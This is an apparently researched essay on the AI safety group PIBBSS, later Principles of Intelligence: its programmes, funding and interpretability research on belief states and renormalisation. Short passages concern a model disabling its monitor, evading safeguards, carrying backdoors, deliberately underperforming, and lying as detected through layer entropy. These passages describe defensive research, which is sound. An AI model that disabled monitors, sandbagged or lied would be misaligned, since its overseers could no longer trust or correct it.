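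Ten months later it launched the longer programme. In its call of 10 October 2023, PIBBSS offered affiliates $5,000 a month for six months, which it could extend to a year after a review. Exceptional candidates could get more money or a full year from the start, and people could join part-time or keep a position elsewhere. PIBBSS also helped with conference travel, computing power and office space. In return, affiliates wrote quarterly reports, attended quarterly retreats and typically had a call with a staff member every two weeks.

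Fellows could arrive knowing almost nothing about AI risk, but affiliates needed a strong understanding of it, evidence of good research judgement and a promising direction to pursue. PIBBSS approached the affiliate programme with an "experimental lens" and said it might expand or shrink it depending on what it learned. It expected to hire two to six people in the first six months and hoped to keep some of them long term, perhaps in permanent posts.

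The programme started in January 2024 and had five affiliates by April. On 9 April, while advertising for staff, PIBBSS described the programme as part of a larger change. For some months the organisers had been shifting resources away from general efforts to bring people into the field and towards research directions they found promising. They expected this to continue, perhaps faster, and planned to rename the organisation to match.

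The first fellowship had relied on mentors to judge what was worth studying. After this change, the staff would decide which parts of other sciences looked useful and find people to pursue them. They called this "horizon scanning", and it involved writing reports on research agendas and noting scientists who might make good affiliates. PIBBSS had very few places to offer, so it otherwise relied on personal recommendations and small public rounds.

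Part of the plan was to recruit established academics from other fields. PIBBSS nicknamed this "Reverse-MATS", since programmes like MATS mostly train people early in their careers. Fernando Rosas, a complex-systems researcher with more than 125 published articles, became an affiliate after attending a PIBBSS retreat in March 2024. When he first looked at AI, he had seen only brute-force efforts to build bigger models and vague discussions of policy, and he had no idea how to start on the questions that interested him.

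### What PIBBSS hoped to gain

The simplest reason for longer support was time. PIBBSS was still enthusiastic about the fellowship in October 2023, but thought that more sustained work could achieve things a summer couldn't. Longer support didn't necessarily cost more per month, either. In an appeal for funds in summer 2024, PIBBSS estimated that an extra fellow cost $30,000 for three months and an affiliate $50,000 for six, or about $10,000 and $8,300 a month. (At its later estimate of $20,000 per fellow, the affiliate would be the more expensive of the two.)

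The shortage of mentors was another reason. If every programme trains people to work on existing agendas, the programmes compete for the same few supervisors. PIBBSS wanted to support people who could start an agenda and later supervise others. Its examples were Adam Shai, an affiliate who was about to take on MATS participants, and Yevgeny Liokumovich, who planned to direct his own students towards singular learning theory. But Liokumovich was a summer fellow, so his case is better evidence for recruiting professors than for offering long contracts.

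PIBBSS also thought the field needed research directions that nobody was leading yet. One of its advisers, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had scouted the mathematician Dan Murfet. PIBBSS credits this with starting developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. The organisers hoped to start other lines of research deliberately.

All this rested on the belief that AI lacks a mature science. People built early bridges by trial and error, and many collapsed. Civil engineers can now say that a particular bridge has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of collapsing under a given load, but nobody can make a comparable statement about a language model.

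This argument fits poorly with PIBBSS's own forecast, which gave significant weight to superintelligent AI arriving within about 3 to 15 years. The bridge engineers in its example had needed a couple of hundred. A science of AI that took ten years to develop would be ready in time only if superintelligent AI arrived in the later part of that range. PIBBSS argued that such a science would be useful whether AI's abilities jumped suddenly or grew smoothly, which is a good response to uncertainty about how AI will develop but doesn't give researchers more time.

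### Safety from the bottom up

PIBBSS wanted developers to be able to build AI that is "safe by design", and it distinguished two approaches. In the top-down approach, engineers specify which actions are safe and build a system that can take only those actions. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which Ammann joined, works this way. PIBBSS chose the bottom-up approach, which is to learn enough about how networks develop and operate to predict reliably what they will do.

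Suppose a developer wants to be sure that an AI system will never disable the software that monitors it. A top-down approach would model the system's surroundings mathematically and require a proof that no permitted action can affect the monitor. A bottom-up approach would need a theory of which kinds of training produce a tendency to disable monitors, and a way to detect that tendency inside the network. Either approach would have to work on the first critical attempt.

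The bottom-up approach put PIBBSS between two established camps. PIBBSS agreed with theorists, such as those at MIRI, that strong safety guarantees require new concepts. But it valued experiments more than they did, and thought that carefully designed tests on current models could lead to theories that also apply to other models.

PIBBSS shared mainstream machine-learning researchers' liking for experiments and quick feedback, but objected to parts of their culture, especially the habit of working to raise benchmark scores. It also thought that tests of a model's outward behaviour would never be enough, because they don't examine how the model produces that behaviour. It expected companies to put a lot of effort into training their models to behave well, so a small nonprofit would presumably add less there.

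### Research with a safety case in mind

Basic research can easily drift from its purpose. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, published by Lucas Teixeira and colleagues in autumn 2024, proposed a way to keep it useful. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the designers of a new reactor to show that core damage is expected less than once every 10,000 years.

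To see what such an argument needs, imagine a reactor that requires emergency cooling once every ten years. It has two backup pumps, and each fails to start one time in 50. If the pumps fail independently, the yearly chance of losing both when they are needed is

0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00004

or 1 in 25,000, which meets the standard. Now suppose that a shared fault also disables both pumps one time in 500. The chance becomes

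0.1 × (0.0004 + 0.002) = 0.00024

or about 1 in 4,200, and the design fails.

Engineers can do this calculation because they know a lot about pumps and what makes them fail together. An AI developer might have two safeguards that each miss one dangerous output in 50, but whether they miss the same ones depends on how the model works inside, and possibly on whether it is trying to evade them. Teixeira and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a proper safety case for sufficiently advanced and dangerous AI. They suggest using the future safety case to guide what basic researchers study.

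Teixeira and colleagues take the term "use-inspired basic research" from Donald Stokes's book *Pasteur's Quadrant*. They want research on AI to mix curiosity and purpose, as the work of Louis Pasteur and Claude Shannon did. Pasteur studied microbes both to understand fundamental biology and to solve problems in public health. Shannon developed information theory at Bell Labs partly because of the wartime need for secure communication.

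They also explain how people from very different fields might cooperate. During the Second World War, physicists and radio engineers worked together on transmitters. The physicists saw a transmitter as an application of electrodynamics and the engineers saw it as a design problem with inputs and outputs, but they could exchange ideas without adopting each other's whole way of thinking. The historian of science Peter Galison calls this a trading zone. A safety case might work similarly. Applied researchers would design tests for it, lawmakers would turn it into standards, and basic researchers would look for the gaps in understanding that prevent anyone from completing it.

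The proposal also helps explain the horizon scanning. Teixeira and colleagues ask whether basic researchers are aiming at safety, and whether applied researchers can see why the work matters. Much of interpretability meets both conditions. People in agent foundations aim at safety, but most engineers can't follow their language, so they need a translator. Most physicists and neuroscientists have no connection with AI safety, and the two communities may never hear of each other. A newcomer without guidance could also make AI more capable instead of safer. Somebody therefore has to find promising scientists and introduce them to the field.

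The historical examples are less persuasive than the reactor example, because Pasteur and Shannon both succeeded, and successes alone don't show how often research with a distant practical aim achieves it. The aim is also so loose that almost any study of neural networks might qualify, since Teixeira and colleagues leave the details of the safety cases to later work and encourage researchers to follow their curiosity. They planned to fix some of this by examining outlines of safety cases and listing the missing pieces as open problems.

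### Did new leaders or funders cause the change?

Nora Ammann's departure came too late to have prompted the turn to in-house research. Ammann announced the move to ARIA on 1 July 2024, almost nine months after the call for affiliates, and said the whole team had been working on the updated vision. Dušan Nešić had run operations since autumn 2022. Teixeira had joined only a little over eight months before the announcement, around October 2023, and had been managing the affiliates' research. Teixeira may have greatly influenced how the programme developed, but the organisers had suggested it before Teixeira arrived.

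In summer 2024 PIBBSS hired Lauren Greenspan, Dmitry Vaintrob and Eric Winsor to set technical priorities for its affiliates and start looking for more affiliates. Greenspan came from high-energy physics, Vaintrob from mathematics, including quantum field theory, and Winsor from interpretability. Their arrival may explain what PIBBSS researched in-house better than why it decided to do in-house research. People from other fields, such as ecology or law, might well have chosen different priorities.

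The influence of funders is harder to judge. Ryan Kidd thought that the main funders of AI safety had moved towards applied research, which would have given PIBBSS a reason to do the same. But the largest recorded grants to PIBBSS were for the fellowship. Open Philanthropy recommended $239,000 for it in March 2023, and Good Ventures records a much larger grant for the same purpose in April 2025. If these grants alone had determined its direction, PIBBSS would have concentrated on summer programmes.

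The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn on grants, was less restrictive. It contributed about $186,000 in 2023, according to Austin Chen of the funding site Manifund. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists another $1,014,000 for general support, which PIBBSS could presumably spend on fellows or staff. However, $994,000 of this was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. At a one-to-one rate, PIBBSS would have to raise $994,000 from other donors to receive all of it.

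That support was also narrower than the total suggests. The fund divided its evaluators into tracks. The three people in one track recommended $1,002,000 of the money, while the six in the main track recommended only $12,000.

Gavin Leech, who had volunteered on PIBBSS's admissions team, said the organisation usually had less than a year's funding, even though its strategy depends on rare successes that may take a long time. This is a bigger problem for in-house research than for the fellowship, because a few months' money is enough to plan a summer but hardly enough to promise an established academic a new career.

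### The three budgets

In its 2024 appeal, PIBBSS published three possible budgets and made the middle one its main request.

| | Bare bones | Main request | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $1.2 million | $3 million | $5.1 million |
| Months of operations | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Average full-time technical staff | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Fellows | 10 | 20 | 20 in each of two years |
| Reading groups per year | 2 | 3 | 5 |

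At $30,000 each, the fellows would account for only 20 to 25% of any of these budgets. The middle budget would fund twice as many fellows as the smallest, but more than two and a half times as much technical staff time (126 months in total, up from 48). PIBBSS clearly intended in-house research to become a large part of its work.

PIBBSS's main funding request comes to $2 million a year, nearly five times the roughly $426,000 in 2023 funding that Chen found in a quick search.

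### Was PIBBSS becoming too conventional?

Kidd supported PIBBSS, but in a comment on its appeal he worried that it was giving up riskier basic research for mainstream interpretability. He recognised that this might bring in more money but thought it would be a mistake, because the field needed a home for "weird ideas" and PIBBSS was the most reputable one available. MATS already supported interpretability and a good deal of applied research.

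A recent PIBBSS mentor who worked on interpretability disagreed when Kidd reposted the comment on a forum. The mentor thought PIBBSS was very unlikely to do nothing but interpretability, and that a healthy share would be 10 to 20%, or one or two people in a cohort of 12. The mentor also thought some applicants whom MATS would reject might bring unusual backgrounds to interpretability, which was immature enough to need weird ideas too. At a PIBBSS retreat, the mentor had seen how much theorists and experimenters could learn from each other.

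These are good reasons to include some interpretability researchers in a fellowship, but they don't address Kidd's worry about the in-house research, where a few staff choose the directions and there are far fewer places. If those staff all favour interpretability, a researcher with a different idea will have nowhere at PIBBSS to continue it after the summer, even if the fellowship cohort is varied.

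### From affiliates to a research division

PIBBSS must have started hiring a new group of affiliates around January 2025, even though it seemed to be returning to the fellowship at the time. Principles of Intelligence's *Introducing PIRAMID*, which appeared by late July 2026, reports that the organisation had spent the previous year and a half testing research directions with these affiliates. In January 2025, PIBBSS had told potential donors that it would use small unrestricted donations to add fellows before affiliates or other technical staff. That priority covered only the next few thousand dollars, so we can infer little from it about the rest of the budget.

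The organisation also renamed itself "Principles of Intelligence" in 2025, dropping the reference to biological and social systems in its original name. On its homepage in February 2026, it still asked what developmental biology could teach people about alignment and how legal systems should handle AI, but it now called itself a research organisation that aims to build scientific foundations for AI safety. It offered affiliates $6,000 to $10,000 a month for 6 to 12 months, up from $5,000 in 2023.

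It had also begun to work with Iliad, which runs programmes on the mathematics of alignment. Together they offered a six-week residency in London for researchers in mathematics, physics, computer science and related fields, with a stipend of $6,000 to $15,000. In early 2026, PrincInt was looking for a research manager who would also oversee a three-month Iliad fellowship in London. Iliad also planned the Iliad Intensive, a taught introduction to technical alignment.

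In the same hiring round, PrincInt wanted research engineers and scientists for a division devoted to "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer AI systems completely. Some would work on short contracts to finish papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and others would join permanently. Planned subjects included new kinds of sparse autoencoder, ways to use interpretability during training, and networks built to be understandable from the start.

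By late July PrincInt had launched PIRAMID, its research division for interpretability based on statistical physics. The division has three teams, and its leaders include several former affiliates. Vaintrob's team develops theories of what networks learn, Andrew Mack's builds tools to find and change what they have learned, and Ari Brill's creates artificial data with a known structure, so that researchers can test the theories and tools against it.

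The teams have set themselves fairly specific goals, which are easier to check than the open-ended aims of the first affiliate programme. Vaintrob's team hoped to show within a few months that a quantity suggested by theory could predict an important change in a real network. Mack's team planned to build a set of tools within a year and test them on practical problems, such as finding hidden backdoors or detecting a model that deliberately underperforms. Brill's team planned to turn its data into a public benchmark, also within a year.

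PIRAMID is funded by the UK AI Security Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund and Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Coefficient Giving, the organisation's largest known funder, therefore now supports in-house research as well as the fellowship. PIRAMID is part of a wider programme, PIAMI, through which PrincInt runs workshops for physicists and interpretability researchers and helps to start new university groups. The organisation is still building the field, but it now ties this part of that work to its own research agenda.

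Kidd was right about the subject of the in-house research. In its 2023 call for affiliates, PIBBSS gave projects on army ants and legal tools as examples of work it liked, whereas all three PIRAMID teams study neural networks. It is less clear that their work is mainstream. The teams start from theories of learning, and they test their tools on data whose structure they already know. These tests address PIBBSS's earlier complaint that interpretability researchers rarely check whether their explanations are faithful. But the teams' topics include sparse autoencoders and hidden backdoors, which many other groups study.

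The fellowship has meanwhile grown to two cohorts a year and still has room for less conventional theory. LessWrong's *PIBBSS*, an index of posts about the organisation, includes a January 2026 call for fellows from Vanessa Kosoy, whose learning-theoretic agenda PIBBSS had classed as purely theoretical in 2024. PrincInt also wanted its new fellowship director to supervise affiliates, so longer-term support still exists alongside PIRAMID. A biologist can still spend a summer on an unusual idea, but is more likely to find a permanent job at the organisation if the idea concerns the internals of neural networks.

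## What did the in-house research produce?

The best-known result came in April 2024, a few months into the affiliate programme, when Adam Shai published an experiment on a small transformer. The transformer's activations formed a fractal that Shai and four collaborators had worked out in advance using computational mechanics, a theory that physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

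### Guessing the state of a hidden machine

A hidden Markov model describes a machine that prints a symbol and changes its internal state at every step. The current state determines the probability of each symbol and each new state, but an observer sees only the symbols. We can treat any collection of text as the output of such a machine if we allow it infinitely many states.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who knows how the machine works, but not where it is in its cycle, can narrow down its position from what it prints. The observer's probabilities for the machine's three states make up a belief state.

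| Symbols seen so far | About to print 0 | About to print 1 | About to print a random bit | Chance that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In three of the rows the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the observer's beliefs differ. After 0, 1 the observer knows that a random bit comes next, followed by 0 and 1, whereas after 1, 0 the observer doesn't know this. A good predictor has to distinguish these beliefs because they lead to different predictions about later symbols.

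The rule for updating a belief after seeing the symbol x is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) 1)

Here η is the row of current probabilities, and T(x) is a table that gives, for each old state, the probability of printing x and moving to each new state. The 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three states and prints A, B or C. Its table for A is:

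| Old state | New state 1 | New state 2 | New state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

Suppose the observer starts with a belief of 1/3 in each state and sees an A. The columns add up to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, and multiplying by 1/3 gives about 0.283, 0.025 and 0.025. These sum to 1/3, which was the chance of seeing an A. Dividing by that total gives the new belief:

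η′ = (0.85, 0.075, 0.075)

Seeing one A has raised the observer's belief in state 1 from 33% to 85%. A second A would raise it to 97%, while a B would lower it to 36% and make state 2 the more likely state, at 59%.

### A fractal in a small transformer

Three probabilities that sum to 1 pick out a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each new symbol, A, B or C, moves the point according to its own rule. If we plot every belief that some sequence can lead to, the points form a fractal, because applying the three rules repeatedly produces ever smaller, distorted copies of the pattern.

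Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers to predict the next symbol of Mess3. They gave it no information about the states. At each position in a sequence, the transformer carries a list of 64 activations from layer to layer, which engineers call the residual stream. The team recorded this list after the last layer for every possible input, and then fitted a linear map

b ≈ Wa + c

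from the activations a to the correct belief b. The values of W and c were the same for all inputs. The map could therefore stretch, rotate and flatten the cloud of activations, but it couldn't move points around one by one.

The flattened cloud closely resembled the predicted fractal. The pattern sharpened gradually during training, and it still appeared when the team fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone can't explain the pattern.

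Mess3 produced the fractal picture that made the result famous, but it is a weak test of whether a network represents more than next-symbol probabilities. The probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability assigned to state 1, and the same formula applies to B and C with the other two states. A network that represented only the next-symbol probabilities would therefore show the same fractal.

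A second process gives better evidence. It prints two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer of this process can have 36 beliefs, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between these beliefs in the network's activations. The theory's predicted distances explained 95% of the variation (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-symbol probabilities explained only 31%. The full arrangement appeared only when the team combined all the layers. That fits the theory, because the last layer needs only the information that affects the next symbol.

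Shai first announced the work in a forum post, also called *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, and later regretted leaving this second process out of the post.

Two large gaps remained. The processes had at most five states and three symbols, whereas a language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. The team also hadn't tested whether the network used the beliefs they found in its activations to make its predictions.

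### What PIBBSS contributed, and how Simplex began

Shai began the project on an outside grant, a Lightspeed Grant, and continued it as a salaried affiliate. Lucas Teixeira, who had worked as a research engineer before joining PIBBSS, became a co-author. PIBBSS says that its engineering help significantly improved the quality and speed of the experiments. This is plausible because Shai was a neuroscientist new to machine learning, but nobody outside the project has assessed the claim.

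Other people and programmes also contributed. Sarah Marzen, another co-author, had helped define the Mess3 process years earlier. Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, worked on the project partly as a participant in MATS. Shai had hoped for about a decade to apply computational mechanics to brains but had never got useful results.

Shai and Riechers went on to found Simplex, a research organisation devoted to this approach. They had secured seed funding just before the post appeared, but Shai thinks the post was very important for raising more money and attracting staff. Riechers turned down a tenure-track position to join. About 600 days after the post, Simplex had around ten people.

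In June 2024 Simplex, PIBBSS and Apart, another AI safety organisation, held a hackathon at which eight teams worked on the theory. One participant found the same belief geometry in recurrent networks, an older design that processes symbols one at a time. Another set a transformer's parameters by hand so that it solved the two-bit task perfectly without a linear arrangement of belief states. Because the task doesn't require this arrangement, it is more interesting that training kept producing it.

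While fundraising in 2024, Simplex listed several ways the approach could fail. The details of a network's design might matter more than the theory allows. The theory is also mainly about optimal prediction, and real models aren't optimal. The method also might not work on the largest models. Much of the research since then has addressed these problems.

### Attention, coins and several beliefs at once

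Transformers are an awkward fit for the theory. The theory's observer updates a belief one symbol at a time, with each belief building on the last, whereas a transformer's attention mechanism, which carries information forward from earlier symbols, processes them in parallel and adds up their separate contributions. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) calculated what beliefs would look like if a predictor could only add contributions this way. PIBBSS was one of the project's funders.

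The result is a simpler shape than the full fractal. In a summary of its recent work, Simplex (2025) reports that the activations just after the first attention layer matched this shape well, though not perfectly. The theory also predicted how much attention the network would give to earlier positions.

Simplex has used belief states to explain in-context learning as well. Suppose a network has trained on flips of 29 coins, whose chances of heads range from 1/30 to 29/30, and now sees flips of the fair one. Before the first flip, it should predict heads with a probability of 50%, which happens to be right. If the first flip is heads, an ideal observer suspects a coin biased towards heads and raises the prediction to

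59/90 ≈ 66%

The predictor at first gets worse at predicting a fair coin, and it recovers only after seeing more flips. Simplex found the same early rise in error in the networks it trained. A model's response to a prompt can therefore depend on everything it learned in training, including what it learned from sources unrelated to the prompt.

A belief can also take many numbers to represent. Five independent machines with three states each have 3⁵, or 243, joint states, so a joint belief about all five needs 242 numbers. Keeping a separate belief about each machine needs only 5 × 2 = 10. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five machines of this size into single symbols and trained transformers on them. Nothing in the data marked the five parts, but 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformers'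 activations.

Training seemed to favor this compact form. When the team randomly replaced a fifth of the symbols, beliefs about the different parts became entangled and storing them separately became somewhat less accurate, but the networks still did so. With more noise, they still learned the compact form within a few hundred training steps, and only later expanded it to predict better. This makes it easier to see how a language model, with a few thousand activations per token at each layer, could hold beliefs about many things at once.

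### Do large language models have belief states?

The best evidence so far comes from Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open language models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 different hidden Markov models. Thirty of these were designed for the study, so the language models had probably not seen them before and had to work out the pattern from the prompt. For each pairing of language model and hidden Markov model, a linear map from the activations at the best layer recovered the correct beliefs about the hidden state with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

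Balcells and colleagues also filled one of the gaps in the 2024 experiment. When they altered the model's activations to match a different belief, its predictions changed accordingly. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

But we shouldn't read too much into the high R² values. The team chose processes with low randomness and distinctive geometry. For most types of process, a linear map could also recover much of the belief when the letters had no pattern or depended only on the previous letter, although it usually did better with the real sequences. The predictions of Qwen3.5-9B, the model the team examined most closely, were typically about as accurate as those of a method that uses only the last three to five letters.

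A network may use a short memory of recent symbols as a simpler substitute for a belief state. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, compared 12 language models with known prediction methods on 75 hidden Markov models, and no method matched the language models in every case. They also trained a tiny transformer on a single three-state process. It learned to weight a few recent symbols, and a formula using the last eight reproduced its calculation almost exactly. Belief states may therefore describe the information a good predictor needs better than they describe how a particular network computes its predictions.

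Ordinary language is harder to study because nobody knows the correct beliefs. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by hiding a variable in otherwise normal prose. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions. Each direction lasted about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbours on a ring.

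Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on about 100 million tokens of this text, and a linear map recovered its beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A control transformer, trained on text in which any direction could follow any other, scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising how each direction changes the text, and the order of the ring added only about 0.08. The network's average activations for the eight directions did reflect the ring, since the true order fitted them best out of 2,520 possible ring orders.

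In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for belief-like shapes that no one had planted, as the model processed ordinary web text. With support from Simplex, Levinson found 13 groups of latents that seemed to form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. If such a shape encodes a belief, a position within it should predict the model's next token better than any single latent does. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

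Only one of the five groups had meanings clear enough for Levinson to test by intervening on the model. It appeared to track grammatical person (first, second or third) and scored 0.42, not far above the 0.36 of the best random group. But it had no predictive advantage in the middle of the shape, where the model should be when it is unsure which person applies. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and I agree. Researchers have shown that language models can form something like belief states when a prompt calls for them, but not that these explain much of what the models do with normal text.

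Finding a belief about a coin or a pronoun is also far from detecting a dangerous plan. Shai has described the research programme as a bet that could fail to be useful at scale. If it succeeds, a general theory of what networks learn might help developers build more capable models as well as safer ones.

### Rosas and the limits of world models

Fernando Rosas, the complex-systems researcher who became an affiliate in 2024, co-authored the 2026 work on separate beliefs. In *AI in a Vat* (2025), Rosas, Alexander Boyd and Manuel Baltieri used computational mechanics to study simulated worlds in which developers could test an AI agent before releasing it. An accurate simulation may take too much computing power to run, so they asked how far developers can simplify one without changing anything the agent could notice.

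Their method extends hidden Markov models to machines that also receive inputs, here the agent's actions. They found a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability, so no single world model is best in every respect. For example, the simulation that needs the least memory may not be the one that lets developers trace the cause of a bad outcome. Part of the reason is that a model built to produce events can be smaller than one built to follow them. The machine that prints 0, 1 and a random bit needs only three states to run, but someone watching it from outside passes through more than three beliefs, as the table above shows.

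Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, including Rosas, studied groups of interacting agents in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026). In their set-up, each agent perceives the other's actions. They proved that an observer who starts with independent beliefs about two such agents can keep those beliefs separate. If each agent has three internal states and the second has three possible actions, a joint belief needs 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 numbers, while separate beliefs need 3 + 9 − 2 = 10.

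Transformers trained on the agents' behaviour stored the beliefs about each agent separately, and a linear map recovered them almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992. When the team replaced the belief about one agent, the prediction moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer with the new belief would expect, though the replacement worked less cleanly for some pairs of agents.

This could help researchers find out what a model predicts a particular person or AI system will do. However, it doesn't establish which things are agents. Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any process with two streams of output can be described as two agents responding to each other, so being able to describe a process this way is no evidence that it really contains two agents.

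### Renormalisation

Separate beliefs may no longer be enough if the observer gets only a blurred version of what the agents do. This blurring is an example of coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer variables. Lauren Greenspan, Dmitry Vaintrob and Teixeira proposed using coarse-graining to interpret neural networks through renormalisation, a set of techniques physicists use to find which details of a system still matter at a larger scale.

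The one-dimensional Ising model is a simple example. It describes a row of atoms, each with a spin s that is either +1 (up) or −1 (down). The probability of an arrangement is proportional to

exp(K s₁s₂ + K s₂s₃ + K s₃s₄ + …)

so neighbours tend to point the same way, and a larger K strengthens the tendency. Suppose we want to ignore every second spin. We add up the probabilities for both values of each spin we drop. The spins that remain turn out to follow the same kind of formula, but with a new strength K′:

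tanh K′ = tanh² K

In a long row of spins, neighbours have correlation tanh K, and spins two places apart have correlation tanh² K. When we drop every second spin, those that were two places apart become neighbours.

If K is 1, then tanh K is about 0.76 and its square is 0.58, which gives a K′ of about 0.66. Repeating the step gives 0.35, then 0.11, then 0.01. Physicists call this sequence a flow and the value it approaches a fixed point. The fixed point here is zero, where the spins are independent. Any other finite K also approaches zero, so all these rows look alike at large enough scales. Yet at each step the smaller description gives exactly the right statistics for the spins it keeps.

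In PIBBSS's 2025 call for collaborators, Greenspan applied the idea to three parts of machine learning. Researchers could coarse-grain the data before using any network, to distinguish large patterns from fine detail. They could coarse-grain a network's activations, replacing thousands of numbers with a few summary variables. Or they could study training, which starts from random parameters and, in some simplified cases, can already be described by equations from the physics of fields.

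Some networks do a version of this by themselves. For example, an image generator that works by gradually removing noise settles the broad composition before the details. In a longer roadmap for the project, Greenspan calls this implicit renormalisation and distinguishes it from the explicit kind, which a researcher applies to make a network understandable. Greenspan regards sparse autoencoders as an early, improvised attempt at explicit renormalisation. The hope was to find better summary variables, and perhaps to show that dangerous large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on most of the small-scale detail.

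### Is there a scale to zoom out along?

The Ising example works because the atoms are in a row, so we know which spins are neighbours. Neurons in an ordinary layer have no such order, and we could shuffle them along with their connections without changing what the network computes. Before coarse-graining a network, we therefore have to decide what counts as close, a choice Greenspan expects to be difficult and critical. Possible measures of closeness include how similarly two features behave and how far apart two tokens are.

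Greenspan acknowledges other problems. An engineer can design a bridge without quantum mechanics because bridges are many orders of magnitude larger than atoms, but networks have no comparable gap between levels. It is also unclear whether networks have useful fixed points, or whether a concept like deception belongs to any particular scale. Greenspan expects a rich analogy between networks and physical systems rather than a strict correspondence.

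The roadmap also draws on an argument by Castellani and other philosophers of science that renormalisation explains nothing without physical facts about the system. The same Ising mathematics describes a magnet losing its magnetism and a liquid turning to gas, so we can't identify the system from the mathematics alone. This could be a serious limitation for safety researchers, because if coarse-graining discards a hidden backdoor, a network with the backdoor might look the same as one without it.

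PIBBSS planned to hire affiliates through the call and divided the work into four programmes. It opened two first, one to test competing notions of scale on toy networks with known answers and one to develop methods that find better features than sparse autoencoders. The other two, on safety guarantees and on large real-world systems, depended on progress in the first two.

The agenda has not yet produced a result as well known as the fractal. Its clearest legacy is PrincInt's PIRAMID division, whose plan to test theories and tools on artificial data closely resembles the first programme. It is not yet clear whether renormalisation will help interpret networks.

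### What happens inside a model when it lies?

Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and Guillaume Corlouer began and finished a smaller study during the first affiliate cohort, and presented it at a workshop of the 2024 ICML machine-learning conference. Psychology experiments suggest that lying takes people more mental effort than telling the truth, and *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs* looked for something similar in language models.

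A language model turns its activations into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer. Dombrowski and Corlouer applied that final step to the activations of earlier layers too, which shows roughly what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. They then measured the uncertainty of each early answer by its entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If a model gives one answer a probability of 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.47 bits. At 60% and 40%, it is 0.97 bits. The researchers also measured how far each layer's answer was from the final one.

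When the models lied, they approached their final answer in later layers than when they told the truth, and the entropy was higher. A monitor might be able to use these differences to detect lies without access to the correct answer.

However, the difference may have little to do with effort. The question "What is the capital of France?" has one true answer and many false ones. A model answering truthfully can put nearly all its probability on Paris, with an entropy close to zero. A model that splits its probability equally among London, Rome and Berlin has an entropy of 1.58 bits, even if lying is no harder for it. To rule this out, researchers would need questions with the same number of plausible true and false answers. They would also need to test models that deceive people without being asked to, since lying on request may work differently.

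### How do affiliates compare with fellows?

In its 2024 fundraising appeal, PIBBSS highlighted five publications. Three began in the summer fellowship: Weil's work on tort law, Oldenburg's work on social norms, and the study of how animals and artificial agents learn over a lifetime. The other two, the belief-state paper and the study of lying, were by affiliates. PIBBSS had by then supported about 50 fellows but was supporting only six affiliates, so the affiliates had produced much more of the highlighted work per person.

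That isn't a fair comparison of the two formats, because affiliates were generally more senior and already had a research direction. They also had at least twice as much time and more money in total, though not more per month. Shai's project had also started before PIBBSS began paying for it.

Three months can be enough to nearly finish a self-contained study. Clarke's counts of latents and Vallinder's Donor Game both led to papers by the end of the year of the fellowship, and they are at least as thorough as the study of lying. The projects differed more in the support they had afterwards. Clarke's team asked for a modest sum to continue and received no bids, while Shai already had a salary, collaborators and seed funding when his first results attracted attention. The belief-state work is now a small field, with contributions from researchers at Cornell, Columbia and elsewhere who have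 no obvious connection to PIBBSS.

Longer support may therefore help most when a first result raises more questions than one person can answer. The fellowship can still bring in people to work on those questions, as it did with Corlouer. Simplex has since mentored PIBBSS fellows.
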